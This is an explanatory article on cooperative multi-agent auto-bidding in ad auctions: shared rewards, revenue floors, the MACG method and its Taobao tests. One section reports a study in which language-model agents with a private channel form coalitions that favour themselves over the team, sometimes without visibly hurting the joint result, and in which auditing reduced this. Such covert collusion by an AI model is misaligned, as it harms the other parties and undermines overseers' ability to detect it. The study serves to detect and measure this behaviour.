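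In the replay, the bids that advertisers had set by hand brought in revenue of only 16.9, with welfare of 64.5. Even the agents with a shared reward paid about three to four times as much. A platform that moves its advertisers from hand-set bids to cooperative agents could see revenue grow and not notice that agents trained on individual rewards would have paid still more. For their own system, Wen and colleagues kept part of the shared reward and added minimum bids that opposing agents set during training.

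### What a shared objective prevents

Platforms have reasons to accept some of this risk, because agents that each pursue their own winnings cause problems too.

One problem a shared objective prevents is domination by large budgets. Suppose a slot is worth 10 to a small shop and 3 to a large chain. The chain's agent, trained on its own winnings, gains 3 by outbidding the shop and can afford to do so repeatedly. With a shared reward, the same move replaces a value of 10 with a value of 3, which lowers the chain's agent's reward by 7. In the two-agent market, an agent with 70% of the money, which Wen and colleagues call an oligarch, won a total value of 36 to 41 under individual rewards, while its rival won 16 to 21. Under the shared reward, an agent with 30% of the money won 20 to 30, up from 16 to 22. Slots went mostly to the advertiser that valued them more, and wealth had less effect on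 who won.

A shared objective protects poor advertisers only if they value the slots highly. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, Group 2 lost most of its sales because others could make better use of the same showings. A shared objective favours the advertisers who add most to the total instead of the richest, and either arrangement can put an advertiser at a disadvantage.

Another problem is wasteful early bidding. Agents that compete hard in the morning can use up their budgets, leaving the afternoon's shoppers to see ads from whichever bidders still have money, even if those ads are a poor match. This happens under truthful bidding in the two-slot example, where A spends everything on the first slot and B wins the second, which it values little. With a shared reward, the later loss lowers both agents' reward. But agents still have to discover the better plan, which becomes harder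 as their number grows. In tests that covered both kinds of reward, Jin and colleagues found the highest total sales with three or four groups. Totals fell with more groups, up to 30, because many agents bid high early on and dropped out.

The third problem concerns advertisers who set their own bids, and its outcome depends on whose sales the shared objective includes. Suppose C bids 9 by hand for a slot worth 9 to it, and A, whose bids come from the platform's agent, values the slot at 4. If the objective counts only the agents' own clients, A's agent adds 4 to the total by bidding 10. A pays 9 for a slot worth 4, but the reward doesn't include the price. If the objective counts every advertiser, a win for A lowers the total from 9 to 4, so A's agent learns not to outbid C.

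Guan and colleagues chose the wider definition for this reason. Their global objective is the GMV of all ads on the platform, including those of self-bidding advertisers. They also combined this objective with the separate goals of advertisers who want clicks, sales or additions to the cart, rather than using a single reward. In their bidding program, one part calculates a bid for the advertiser's own goal, another calculates a bid for total GMV, and a third sets the weight of each in the current auction.

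The researchers removed each part in turn and replayed the auctions of August 9, 2020, to see what it contributed. The scores combine each goal with a penalty related to cost, and 100% is the score of the bidding method Alibaba was using at the time.

| Version | Global GMV | Click seekers | Sales seekers | Cart seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 111.6% | 106.2% | 107.2% | 112.9% |
| Global part only | 112.4% | 101.3% | 109.9% | 103.2% |
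| Own-goal part only | 105.3% | 104.9% | 106.4% | 107.8% |

The program that pursued only total GMV did slightly better on GMV, but advertisers seeking clicks or cart additions, who accounted for almost half of the ads, lost most of their benefit. Their loss was milder than group 2's, because nobody did worse than under the old method. Removing the global part of the objective lowered every score, including those for the advertisers' own goals, so some cooperation helped even the advertisers who did not care about the team's total.

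### When agents form a team within the team

The bidding programs described so far only maximise their reward. If a platform builds its agents on language models instead, it usually states the shared objective in the instructions, and the agents may not follow it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Colosseum*, using teams of language-model agents that had to plan hospital transfers, divide up software tasks or schedule meetings. They told the agents to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. The agents discussed their plans in a public channel and then each chose an action.

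To detect favouritism, the researchers gave two members of a team a private channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only the public one. They calculated each agent's regret, which is the best reward it could have had, given what everyone else did, minus the reward it got. An agent that received 8 when another choice would have given it 10 has a regret of 2. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the two members. If it rises when the private channel opens, the pair has done better relative to the others.

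With no instruction to favour each other, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. Chance alone would produce a rise in about half of the models if the channel had no effect. The pair also had more opportunity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In one of the private messages they print, an agent just proposes that the two take different tasks to avoid duplicating work. A language model that rated the messages for collusion gave clearly higher scores in only 2 of the 19 cases, and the team's joint result changed little.

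The evidence is stronger for agents with a reason to collude. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, and the collusion rating rose clearly in 15 as well. They describe such an agent as one that maximises

(1 − λ) × the team's objective + λ × the coalition's objective

where λ runs from 0 for a loyal agent to 1 for one that ignores the team. The agents do not calculate λ. It is a way for an auditor to describe how far their behaviour has moved.

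Some coalitions gained without visibly hurting the team's result. In the hospital task, the researchers told certain agents to help their coalition but keep the joint result unchanged. When a coalition included the agent in charge of shared supplies, the team's overall regret stayed at the level of an honest team's, and the coalition usually did better than the other agents. A similar coalition among bidding agents could shift sales towards its own advertisers while total GMV stayed normal, so a platform would have to compare results for individual advertisers to find it.

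Collusion in *Colosseum* differs from what Wen and colleagues observed. The coalitions in *Colosseum* departed from the shared objective, whereas Wen and colleagues' agents bid low because they served it well. Making agents more obedient would help against the coalitions but would not raise the bids.

Messages alone are also a poor guide to what agents do. Nakamura and colleagues found cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to favour each other and then acted normally, as well as pairs that gained an advantage with harmless-looking messages. In their tests, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records before others acted on them both reduced collusion significantly. Bidding programs like those of Wen and colleagues exchange no messages and make no claims, so a platform can examine only their bids and payments.

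## The revenue constraint: what it requires and what it leaves open

A shared goal such as total GMV does not determine the price, so Guan and colleagues' bidding problem also requires the advertisers' total payments to reach a set fraction of total GMV. They call the whole problem MACG, short for Multi-Agent Cooperative bidding Games.

### The full bidding problem

MACG covers one day of auctions among ads that use the platform's software and ads from self-bidding advertisers. Together, all the bids determine two quantities for each ad i and auction j. eᵢⱼ is 1 if ad i wins auction j and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢⱼ is what the winner pays per showing on average, which is the runner-up's click rate times the runner-up's bid.

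Total GMV, written f₀, covers both groups of ads. Each ad that uses the software also has its own goal, fᵢ, which is the expected number of clicks, cart additions or sales from the auctions it wins. The software chooses its bids to maximize f₀ and all the fᵢ under five conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σⱼ eᵢⱼwᵢⱼ ≤ Bᵢ | Ad i spends no more than its daily budget Bᵢ |
| Σⱼ eᵢⱼwᵢⱼ / Σⱼ eᵢⱼCTRᵢⱼ ≤ Cᵢ | Ad i pays at most Cᵢ per click on average (CTR is the click rate) |
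| fᵢ ≥ Fᵢ | Ad i achieves at least the result Fᵢ |
| Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢⱼwᵢⱼ ≥ η f₀ | All ads together pay at least the fraction η of total GMV |
| Σᵢ eᵢⱼ ≤ 1 | At most one ad wins each auction |

The revenue constraint applies once, to the whole market, while the conditions on budget, click price and minimum result apply separately to each ad that uses the software.

No set of bids is likely to maximise every goal at once, since a slot that goes to the ad with the most sales can't also go to an advertiser seeking clicks. Guan and colleagues therefore look for Pareto optimal solutions, in which no goal can improve without another getting worse.

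The minimum result Fᵢ gives advertisers a reason to keep using the software. Guan and colleagues estimate it from old auction records and say it should be at least what the advertiser would get by bidding by hand. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, group 2 sold less under a shared reward than with hand-set bids, an outcome that such a minimum would have ruled out.

Platform revenue appears only in the fourth condition. Once payments reach the floor, MACG attaches no value to any further revenue.

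### Why the floor moves with sales

A fixed sum would be simpler, but Guan and colleagues say that choosing one involves "ambiguity and risk". Suppose the ads on a shopping site bring in sales of 1,000 on an ordinary day, 3,000 during a festival and 500 on a quiet day, and that under competition advertisers pay a tenth of their sales for ads. A fixed floor of 100 suits the ordinary day. During the festival, the agents could satisfy it while paying a third of the competitive 300. On the quiet day, it would make advertisers pay twice the competitive 50. If the floor is instead a share η of sales, with η set to 0.1, it is 100, 300 and 50 on the three days.

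Guan and colleagues describe η as a reasonable take rate, the share of sales (GMV) that the platform collects. The floor moves with sales but does not depend on how strong the competition is. If the runner-up in an auction leaves the market and a weaker bidder replaces it, the competitive price falls, but the same ad wins, so GMV and the required payment stay the same.

### One auction at different values of η

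In the auction where A values the slot at 10 and B values it at 6, suppose these values are also the expected GMV of the two ads, so total value V can stand for total GMV. A bids 10 and wins, so V is 10 and revenue P equals B's bid. The constraint P ≥ ηV therefore requires B to bid at least 10η.

| η | B's lowest allowed bid | A's value minus payment | Revenue compared with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
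| 0 | 0 | 10 | All 6 lost |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | One third lost |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | One third higher |

These values of η are large to keep the numbers simple. Real values would be far smaller, since advertisers also have to pay for the goods they sell.

At 0.4, the constraint prevents a collapse in revenue but still allows the agents to pay 2 less than the competitive price of 6. At 0.6, it restores the competitive price, but only because B's value happens to be 60% of A's.

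At 0.8, B has to bid 8 for a slot worth 6 to it, and A pays 2 more than it would under competition. B loses nothing as long as A wins, but if A's bid dropped to 7, B would win the slot and pay 7. A platform could forbid agents from bidding more than a slot is worth to their advertiser, but then the agents could meet the floor only by letting B win. V would fall to 6 and the required payment to 4.8, and A's agent could make B pay enough by bidding 5 and losing. The constraint would then cut GMV by 40%.

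### How the constraint changes the objective

A standard method for problems with constraints is to add each constraint to the objective with a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. For the revenue constraint this gives

V + λ(P − ηV) = (1 − λη)V + λP

where λ is zero or positive. With a positive λ, higher payments raise the objective. The weight on V also shrinks, because a larger V raises the payments required.

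λ is positive only if the constraint costs something. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, explain that under suitable conditions the multiplier measures how fast the best achievable result worsens as the constraint tightens. In the single auction that rate is zero, because B can raise its bid from 0 to 4, or to 8, without changing V. The constraint excludes bids below 10η but doesn't favour any bid above that. A program that learns from rewards therefore needs an explicit penalty for missing the floor.

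For agents that share a reward of V − P, the constraint does have a cost, because each extra unit of payment lowers the reward by one. So λ is 1, and the objective becomes

V − P + (P − ηV) = (1 − η)V

Once the agents have pushed revenue down to the floor, they can't reduce their total payments any further, so they can improve their joint result only by raising V. A revenue constraint thus gives even agents that behave like a bidding ring a reason to raise GMV, as long as their budgets allow them to pay.

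### When budgets make the floor expensive

When budgets are tight, the constraint can leave agents that share V worse off too. In the earlier two-slot example, A values both slots at 10 but has a budget of 6, while B values them at 6 and 2 and has plenty of money. Suppose that η is 0.4 and that neither bids more than a slot is worth to it. The table shows the most the platform can collect, ignoring the tiny differences needed to decide who wins.

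| Winners of the two slots | V | Highest possible P | Required payment, 0.4V | Floor met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 20 | 6 | 8 | No |
| B, then A | 16 | 8 | 6.4 | Yes |
| A, then B | 12 | 6 | 4.8 | Yes |
| B, then B | 8 | 8 | 3.2 | Yes |

The arrangement with the highest GMV breaks the constraint, because A cannot pay the 8 required. To meet it, the agents have to give up at least 4 of V by letting B win the first slot. Whether they do so depends on λ. If λ is below about 1.1, the objective V + λ(P − 0.4V) is still highest when A gets both slots. Between 1.1 and 2.5, it is highest in the second row, which is the best arrangement that meets the floor. Above 2.5, the weight on V turns negative, and the objective is highest when B gets both slots, even though V falls to 8. A platform that chose a very large penalty would therefore lose most of the value that the shared objective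 was meant to create.

The first and third rows show how agents can satisfy a ratio without paying more. The platform collects 6 in both rows. In the first, this is 30% of GMV, which breaks the rule. In the third, GMV has dropped from 20 to 12, so the same 6 is 50% and satisfies the rule. Agents that maximised V perfectly would choose the second row, but agents still learning by trial and error could settle on the third.

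The same limit applies to whole markets. If all advertisers' budgets add up to 100 and η is 0.1, total GMV cannot exceed 1,000 without breaking the constraint. During a shopping festival, when the same ads could bring in 3,000 in sales, the agents would have to forgo sales unless advertisers raised their budgets. If the minimum results Fᵢ together required more than 1,000 in sales, no set of bids would satisfy all the conditions.

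A related problem arises when an individual advertiser sets a minimum average price per click, hoping to get better showings. *Lightweight Auto-bidding based on Traffic Prediction in Live Advertising* (2025) finds that meeting this minimum can require deliberately buying expensive showings of little value. It adds that this conflict should be less common in practice, because showings to likely buyers tend to be both more valuable and more expensive. This correlation helps when the minimum only affects which showings the advertiser buys, but not when the market lacks the budget to pay ηV.

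In *Optimising Trade-offs Among Stakeholders in Ad Auctions*, Bachrach, Ceppi and colleagues (2014) prove more generally that revenue floors act like weights, but for a different problem, that of a search engine designing its own auction. An auction that is optimal under minimum levels of revenue, welfare or clicks also maximises some weighted sum of the three. They prefer to start from minimum levels because a platform rarely knows the right weights but can ask, for example, how to serve users better without losing revenue.

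Their theorem requires that the platform can choose between arrangements at random. In the two-slot example, using the first arrangement four-ninths of the time and the second five-ninths of the time would meet the floor on average and raise average V to 17.8. The theorem also assumes that advertisers bid truthfully or reach a suitable equilibrium, so that who wins determines how much the platform earns. But in MACG, the agents can change the price without changing the winner, so the theorem supports the Lagrangian only as an analogy.

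### A floor on the total leaves single auctions free

Suppose the platform runs the auction between A and B twice, with no budget limits and η at 0.4. Total GMV is 20, so payments must come to at least 8. The winner could pay 4 each time, or 8 the first time and 0 the second. Both cases satisfy the constraint, although the second combines an overcharge with complete bid suppression. If the two auctions had different winners, one advertiser would pay for the other's discount.

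Across many auctions, agents could meet the floor by bidding competitively in most and colluding fully in the rest. In 1,000 auctions like this one, the competitive revenue is 6,000 and the floor is 4,000, so the agents could pay the full 6 in 667 auctions and nothing in the other 333.

Self-bidding advertisers can make this easier, because the constraint counts everyone's payments. Suppose a self-bidding advertiser bids 8 in the first of the two auctions, so A has to pay 8. That payment alone satisfies the constraint for both auctions. In the second, where the agents face only each other, B can bid zero. A platform that checked only the total would miss that its own agents had suppressed the price completely in the only auction where they could.

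Balseiro, Lin and colleagues, in *Dynamic Revenue Sharing*, measured how much this kind of freedom can be worth to an ad exchange. The exchange sells slots on behalf of websites and promises to keep no more than a fixed share of the revenue. Their baseline was a simple rule that used a reserve price to protect the website's share and minimum price in every auction. In simulations with data from a major exchange, better policies that still respected the limit in each auction raised the exchange's profit by 1.23% to 1.64%. When the limit applied only to the total across auctions, profit rose by 8.53% to 9.55%, because the exchange could take a loss on some slots and recover it on others. The setting is different, and the exchange in the study gains from the freedom instead of losing by it. But the results are some evidence that a capable optimiser will find uses for whatever a limit on the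 total leaves open.

Balseiro and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the limit must hold for the running total at every moment. For the two auctions, it would allow payments of 8 and then 0, but not 0 and then 8, because the first auction alone requires 4. It would stop agents from postponing payments, but they could still overpay early and collude later.

A floor in each auction closes this gap. *PlatformBid* uses both kinds of constraint. Its general formula allows a condition on total revenue, such as requiring at least as much as an existing bidding method earns. Its simulator sets a minimum price for each slot at 80% of the lowest price that would have won it in the original data. Yang and colleagues added this minimum after noticing that agents could lower their bids together, particularly when conversions were rare and the agents therefore had little feedback.

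In the auction between A and B, where the original price was 6, the minimum would be 4.8. If the winner pays at least that much in each of two such auctions, they bring in at least 9.6 and neither slot is free. But the simulator leaves a slot unsold if the winning bid is below the minimum. If demand fell and the best bid was 4, a minimum on total revenue would allow the sale as long as other auctions made up the difference, while a minimum on each auction would block it. The method also needs a reliable earlier price for each slot. If the agents that produced the records were already colluding, a minimum set at 80% of their prices would offer little protection.

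### How Guan and colleagues derive their bidding formula

To find bids that satisfy MACG, Guan and colleagues divide it into two simpler problems, solve each one separately and then combine the answers.

The first problem keeps only total GMV, the revenue constraint and the rule of one winner per auction. Its solution is the familiar bid αⱼ × purchase rate × item price, with one αⱼ for all the software's ads in auction j, but the constraint now sets a minimum for αⱼ. In the auction between A and B, B bids 6αⱼ, so αⱼ must be at least 10η/6. This minimum is 0.67 for η = 0.4, 1 for η = 0.6 and 1.33 for η = 0.8.

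If the software controls all the bids and at least two ads compete, such a bid is optimal for this first problem. Ranking by GMV produces the highest V, and because the problem contains no budgets, a large enough αⱼ can raise the price to any required level.

Bids set by hand complicate the choice of αⱼ. Suppose the software's best ad has an expected GMV of 0.10 per showing, and the click rate times the bid is 0.02 for an ad whose bid is set by hand. The software's ad wins if αⱼ is above 0.2. That is the right result if the hand-bid ad has an expected GMV of 0.06, but if its expected GMV is 0.15, it should win, so αⱼ should stay below 0.2. A low αⱼ may leave too little revenue, and other auctions would then have to make up the shortfall.

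Guan and colleagues argue that the bid keeps its form when the constraint covers many auctions, because the constraint is linear in the variables eᵢⱼ that record who wins. The constraint is linear only if each win adds a fixed payment, but when B lowers its bid from 6 to 4, the payment changes even though the winner stays the same. They acknowledge elsewhere that MACG cannot treat payments as constants, so they have not proved that the bid keeps its form.

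The second problem concerns one advertiser with its own goal, budget and limit on the price per click. For this, Guan and colleagues borrow a result from Yang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Bid Optimization by Multivariable Control in Display Advertising*, another Alibaba group. Take a showing with value v, click rate c and price w. Let μ be the multiplier for the budget and ν the multiplier for the limit C on the price per click. The showing is worth winning if

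v − μw − ν(w − Cc) ≥ 0

The term μw charges the showing for the budget it uses. The last term charges it for clicks that cost more than C, or credits it for clicks that cost less. Solving for w gives the highest price worth paying. Dividing by the click rate turns this into a bid per click:

bid = β × (v / c) + γC, where β = 1 / (μ + ν) and γ = ν / (μ + ν)

In a second-price auction, an advertiser that bids this amount wins the showings worth winning and loses the others. The formula can produce a positive bid even for a worthless click. If μ and ν are both 0.5 and C is 2, the advertiser bids 1 for such a click. Buying it for 1 lets the advertiser pay 3 for a valuable click and keep the average at 2.

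Yang, Li and colleagues use linear programming duality to prove that this form is optimal for one advertiser. The proof takes the price of every showing as given, and finding the right multipliers in advance would require knowing every price that day. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is optimal only if competitors leave their bids unchanged, so the proof does not cover several agents learning at once.

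They then add the two answers together. With k₀, k₁ and k₂ as weights for the software to learn, ad i bids

k₀ × αⱼ × purchase rate × item price + k₁ × βᵢ × (value per click) + k₂ × γᵢ × Cᵢ

The first term serves total GMV and the other two serve the advertiser's own goal. For an advertiser seeking clicks, every click has the same value, so the middle term gives the same bid in every auction. Suppose this term alone gives a bid of 0.60, there is no limit on the click price, and αⱼ is 0.2. For shoes priced at 50, an ad with a purchase rate of 4% then has a global bid of 0.40, and one with a purchase rate of 1% has a global bid of 0.10. Giving equal weight to the global bid and the private bid of 0.60 produces final bids of 0.50 and 0.35. The second ad's bid is still lower, but the ad is more likely to win clicks than under the global term alone.

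Guan and colleagues say that they "heuristically construct" this combination because finding the optimal bid for the full problem directly "seems intractable". They argue, but do not prove, that the formula is flexible enough to include every Pareto optimal solution. The formula also does not close the gap left by a floor on the total. Because αⱼ can differ between auctions, it could be 1.33 in one and almost zero in the next, which would produce the payments of 8 and 0.

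The formula lets αⱼ take any value, but the software that Guan and colleagues built restricts it. The software starts from the ads' past advertising spending divided by their past GMV, averaged over the ads in the auction. A small neural network then multiplies this historical take rate by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. With a rate of 0.2 and expected sales of 2 per click, the global bid must lie between 0.28 and 0.52. Another network adjusts the private bid within the same range of factors, and a third mixes the two bids. The software omits the formula's term for the click-price limit, so the networks have to allow for the limit through their adjustments. Training replaces the revenue constraint with a score that penalises any departure from an older method's revenue.

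These narrow ranges protect revenue in every auction where two of the software's ads compete, whatever η is, because the runner-up's bid cannot fall close to zero. But the protection on the global bid depends on the historical take rate. If the network always chose the lowest factor and the platform kept recalculating the rate from the resulting payments, the global bid could fall to about 17% of its original level in five rounds. A fixed η would stop this decline once total payments reached the floor.

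## Training under a revenue constraint, and what the tests show

Guan and colleagues trained a very small bidding program, made up of five neural networks with 180 adjustable numbers, or parameters, in total. Three agent networks adjust the private bids, one each for ads that seek clicks, sales and cart additions. A shared network adjusts the global bid, and an allocation network mixes the private and global bids. Each network has eight inputs, four hidden units and one output, which requires 8 × 4 + 4 = 36 parameters.

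All ads with the same goal use the same agent network, because an ad that rarely appears would produce too few records to train its own network. The allocation network takes only averages over the ads in an auction as input, so it gives them all the same mixing weight. Guan and colleagues expect this weight to favour the private bids when the competing ads have similar expected GMV, since the choice of winner then hardly affects total GMV.

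### The search for good parameters

Training uses a simulator that replays one day of recorded auctions. For each auction, the simulator has a list of the competing ads and their predicted click and purchase rates. It replaces the old bids with new ones, ranks the ads again and charges the winner the second price. Clicks and sales are predictions, since no shoppers are involved.

The program does not learn by reinforcement learning, which Guan and colleagues found to converge poorly in such a changeable market. They use an evolutionary search instead:

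1. Draw 10,000 random sets of the 180 parameters.
2. Replay the day's auctions with each set and calculate its score.
3. Keep the 2,000 sets with the highest scores.
4. Make five slightly altered copies of each, which gives 10,000 new candidates, and return to step 2.

From the second round on, the search also rejects any candidate whose global score or lowest advertiser score is worse than the previous round's best. Scores level off after about ten rounds.

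One search therefore sets the bids of all the software's ads together. The agents could collude without coordinating if the search found parameters that lower all the bids. The search would keep those parameters only if they scored well enough.

### The score that replaces the floor

The fraction η from the formal problem does not appear in training. The score instead compares each candidate with OCPC (optimised cost per click), Alibaba's bidding method at the time, on the same auctions. A ratio of 1.1 means 10% more than under OCPC. The global score covers all ads, including those with hand-set bids:

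global score = GMV ratio − 1 − |payment ratio − 1|

Each group of ads that uses the software has its own score:

- Click seekers: click ratio − ratio of average prices per click
- Sales seekers: GMV ratio − payment ratio
- Cart seekers: ratio of cart additions − payment ratio

The search ranks candidates by the global score plus 1.2 times the lowest of these three.

The global score uses the absolute value of the change in payments from the OCPC level, so it penalises increases as well as decreases. Guan and colleagues penalise lower payments to prevent collusion, and higher payments because advertisers would be unhappy to pay more, even for better results. This differs from the formal constraint when sales grow. Suppose OCPC produces GMV of 1,000 and payments of 100, and η is 0.1. If a new program raises GMV to 1,100, the formal constraint requires payments of at least 110. In the global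 score, payments of 110 cancel the whole gain, because 1.1 − 1 − 0.1 = 0. The program scores best if payments stay at 100, which would break the formal constraint.

The penalty also depends on OCPC's revenue being a sensible target. If bids under OCPC were already too low, the score would help keep them there.

### What happens when all payments fall

Guan and colleagues do not work out whether their combined score discourages collusion, but the formulas allow a simple check. Suppose all payments fall by a fraction x while the same ads keep winning. GMV, clicks and cart additions do not change. The payment ratio drops to 1 − x, so the global score falls by x. Every advertiser score rises by x, because each group gets the same results for less money. The combined score changes by

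−x + 1.2x = 0.2x

It goes up. The table gives some examples, all starting from OCPC's results.

| Change in payments, same winners | Global score | Each advertiser score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| 50% lower | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| 20% higher | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.44 |

The penalty has equal slopes on both sides, but the combined score strongly discourages overpayment and slightly rewards underpayment. If the weight were below 1 instead of 1.2, the score would discourage both.

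Self-bidding advertisers make the problem worse. If they account for 20% of payments and keep paying the same, a 50% cut by everyone else lowers the global score by only 0.40. The advertiser scores rise by 0.50, so the combined score rises by 0.20, twice as much as before. But a cut that benefits only one of the three groups usually gains nothing, because the search uses only the lowest advertiser score.

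So the penalty alone would not stop a general fall in payments. The rejection rule helps, since a pure payment cut lowers the global score and the search discards it. But the rule has no effect in the first round, and later it compares candidates with the previous round instead of with OCPC. It also allows the search to use part of a gain in sales to cover a loss of revenue. Suppose the best candidate so far has raised every group's results and total GMV by 5% with payments unchanged, and that the next round produces two better ones:

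| Candidate | Global score | Lowest advertiser score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best: results +5%, payments unchanged | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.110 |
| Results +10%, payments unchanged | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.220 |
| Results +10%, payments −4% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.228 |

Both new candidates pass the rule, and the one that costs the platform 4% of its revenue ranks first.

The remaining protection is the range of 0.7 to 1.3 for the networks' correction factors. If the private and global bids both start at a factor of 1, this limits a uniform cut to 30%. However, the allocation network can lower bids further by shifting weight from the private bid to the global bid. Suppose again that the historical take rate is 0.2 and a click brings in expected sales of 2. For a sales-seeking ad, the published formulas give a private bid of 2 and a global bid of 0.40 before correction, and the correction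 range keeps the global bid at 0.28 or above. The final bid is 1.20 with equal weights, but it drops to about 0.40 if nearly all the weight moves to the global bid. The bids of all sales-seeking ads in the auction drop by the same two-thirds, so their order stays the same and the price falls with them.

Even then, the minimum of 0.28 rules out a complete collapse as long as the historical rate holds. The rejection rule and this lower limit together must produce much of the effect that appears to come from the revenue penalty.

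### Tests on recorded auctions

For the offline tests, Guan and colleagues sampled a billion auctions with nearly a million ads from each of four days in 2020. They trained on data from July 15 and tested on data from July 16, then repeated this with August 8 and 9. The table shows the scores for July 16. Those for August 9 differ by at most 2.3 points.

| Bidding method | Global | Click seekers | Sales seekers | Cart seekers |
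|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCPC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed bid per keyword | 87.1% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| System of Zhao and colleagues, adapted | 103.4% | 93.6% | 103.3% | 97.5% |
| System of Jin and colleagues, adapted | 105.9% | 95.6% | 105.7% | 98.7% |
| MACG | 110.4% | 107.5% | 107.1% | 113.2% |
| MACG, own-goal networks only | 104.2% | 105.3% | 104.5% | 108.1% |
| MACG, shared network only | 114.3% | 102.1% | 110.7% | 102.6% |
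| MACG, fixed mixing weight | 109.9% | 106.1% | 106.7% | 112.8% |

MACG outperformed OCPC and both earlier multi-agent systems on every score. The comparison somewhat favours MACG, because its training used these scores, whereas the earlier systems optimised only GMV within budgets. That helps explain why they did worse than OCPC for advertisers who wanted clicks or cart additions.

The last three rows are ablations, versions with a part removed. As on August 9, removing the shared network lowered every score, while removing the agent networks raised total GMV but hurt click and cart seekers. The allocation network mattered much less, since replacing its variable mix with a fixed weight lowered scores by only 0.4 to 1.4 points across the two test days. A platform worried about revenue could therefore fix the weight to remove one way of lowering all the bids, with very little loss in performance.

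None of the ablations removed the revenue term, so the experiments cannot show how far payments would have fallen without it.

The published scores give some indirect information about revenue. OCPC's raw score against itself is 0, since every ratio is 1, so the 100% in the table must come from a rescaling that Guan and colleagues do not explain. The simplest possibility is that they added 1. If so, MACG's global score of 110.4% means that GMV rose by 10.4% plus the percentage by which payments rose or fell. GMV could have risen by 10.4% with payments unchanged, or by 15.4% with payments 5% lower.

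The same reasoning applies to Jin and colleagues' system, which had no defence against collusion. If it had halved revenue, it would have needed a 55.9% gain in GMV to reach its score of 105.9%. Revenue is therefore unlikely to have fallen that far in this replay, even without protection, which makes the replay a weak test of whether MACG's protection works.

### Fifteen days on Taobao

From September 12 to 26, 2020, Guan and colleagues ran MACG on 20% of Taobao's search traffic and OCPC on another 20%. Almost ten million ads took part, and they retrained the program each day on the previous day's records. The global score averaged 4.42% higher under MACG than under OCPC, with a standard deviation of 0.75% between days. The advertiser scores also improved and were similarly stable.

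The online gains in the global score were about five points smaller than the offline ones. Guan and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulator counts predicted sales, and purchases are so rare that the predictions are often wrong. The auction records also leave out any ad whose budget had already run out, even though it might still have had money under the new bids.

The result is good evidence that revenue did not collapse, because a 30% loss would have required a GMV gain of over 34%. A smaller loss is still possible, since Guan and colleagues do not report the changes in GMV and revenue separately. GMV might have risen by 4.42% with steady revenue, or by 7.42% with revenue 3% lower. The stable scores also suggest that revenue did not decline day by day, although two weeks may be too short for lower payments to have much effect on the historical take rates.

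Later tests show that reporting separate figures is practical. In a 13-day test on Kuaishou's live-streaming ads, Yang and colleagues reported that advertisers' payments rose by 0.30% and a separate measure of conversions by 0.68%. *PRO-Bid* (2026) describes a seven-day test of its bidding method on a large shopping platform and gives a separate figure for how well the bids respected advertisers' limits, which improved by 6.18%. Those limits concern what advertisers pay, not what the platform earns, but a platform could report compliance with a revenue floor in the same way.

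### Fixed penalties and learned multipliers

MACG struggles with payment cuts because it uses a fixed penalty, which other gains can outweigh. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, sets out when such a penalty gives the same answer as a real constraint. A smooth penalty, such as the square of the shortfall, generally needs an infinite weight to match the constraint. In the payment-cut example, suppose the program gains 1.2x from a cut of x and loses cx² under a squared penalty with weight c. The best cut is 0.6/c, so even a weight of 10 leaves revenue 6% short.

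A penalty with a sharp corner at the target, such as MACG's absolute value, can work with a finite weight under suitable conditions, but the weight must be large enough. For a uniform payment cut, it must exceed 1.2, and MACG's weight is only 1. The threshold rises to 1.5 if self-bidding advertisers account for a fifth of payments and don't change what they pay.

A platform can avoid guessing the weight by letting training adjust it. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which studies limits shared by several agents, describes the standard method. Applied to a revenue floor, the rule after each round of training is

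new λ = max(0, λ + step size × shortfall)

where λ, the multiplier, is the weight on revenue. Suppose λ starts at 1, the step size is 0.5 and revenue is 0.2 below the required level. After three rounds, λ has risen to 1.3 and the payment cut no longer raises the score. If revenue later exceeds the floor, the shortfall becomes negative and λ falls again.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) compared the two approaches on a small classification task. They required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%, and tried the same 20 values first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for a multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average within one percentage point of the target, but none of the fixed weights did. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. They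 accept that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

They criticise penalties that add the limited quantity itself to the objective, but exempt penalties that apply only to violations. MACG's term is closer to the second kind, though it also penalises surplus revenue. One of their other arguments still applies to MACG, which is that anyone can check the level set by a constraint, whereas lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning. In MACG, raising the weight on advertisers from 0.8 to 1.2 looks like a technical adjustment, but it changes whether a general cut in payments raises or lowers the score.

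Learned multipliers can also fail to settle. In the payment-cut example, the program does best by cutting payments as far as it can while λ is below 1.2 and restoring them once λ is above 1.2, so λ can keep swinging back and forth. Ramirez and colleagues saw this kind of instability in a simple mathematical problem and had to damp the updates to stop it.

Experiments with several agents show similar problems. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), agents jointly controlling a simulated walking robot exceeded their limit for a period late in training, then returned below it. With much tighter limits, the method succeeded on one robot but failed on two arrangements of another within a million steps. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports that training was unstable when the limit allowed no violations,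 and that results depended heavily on how fast the multiplier changed.

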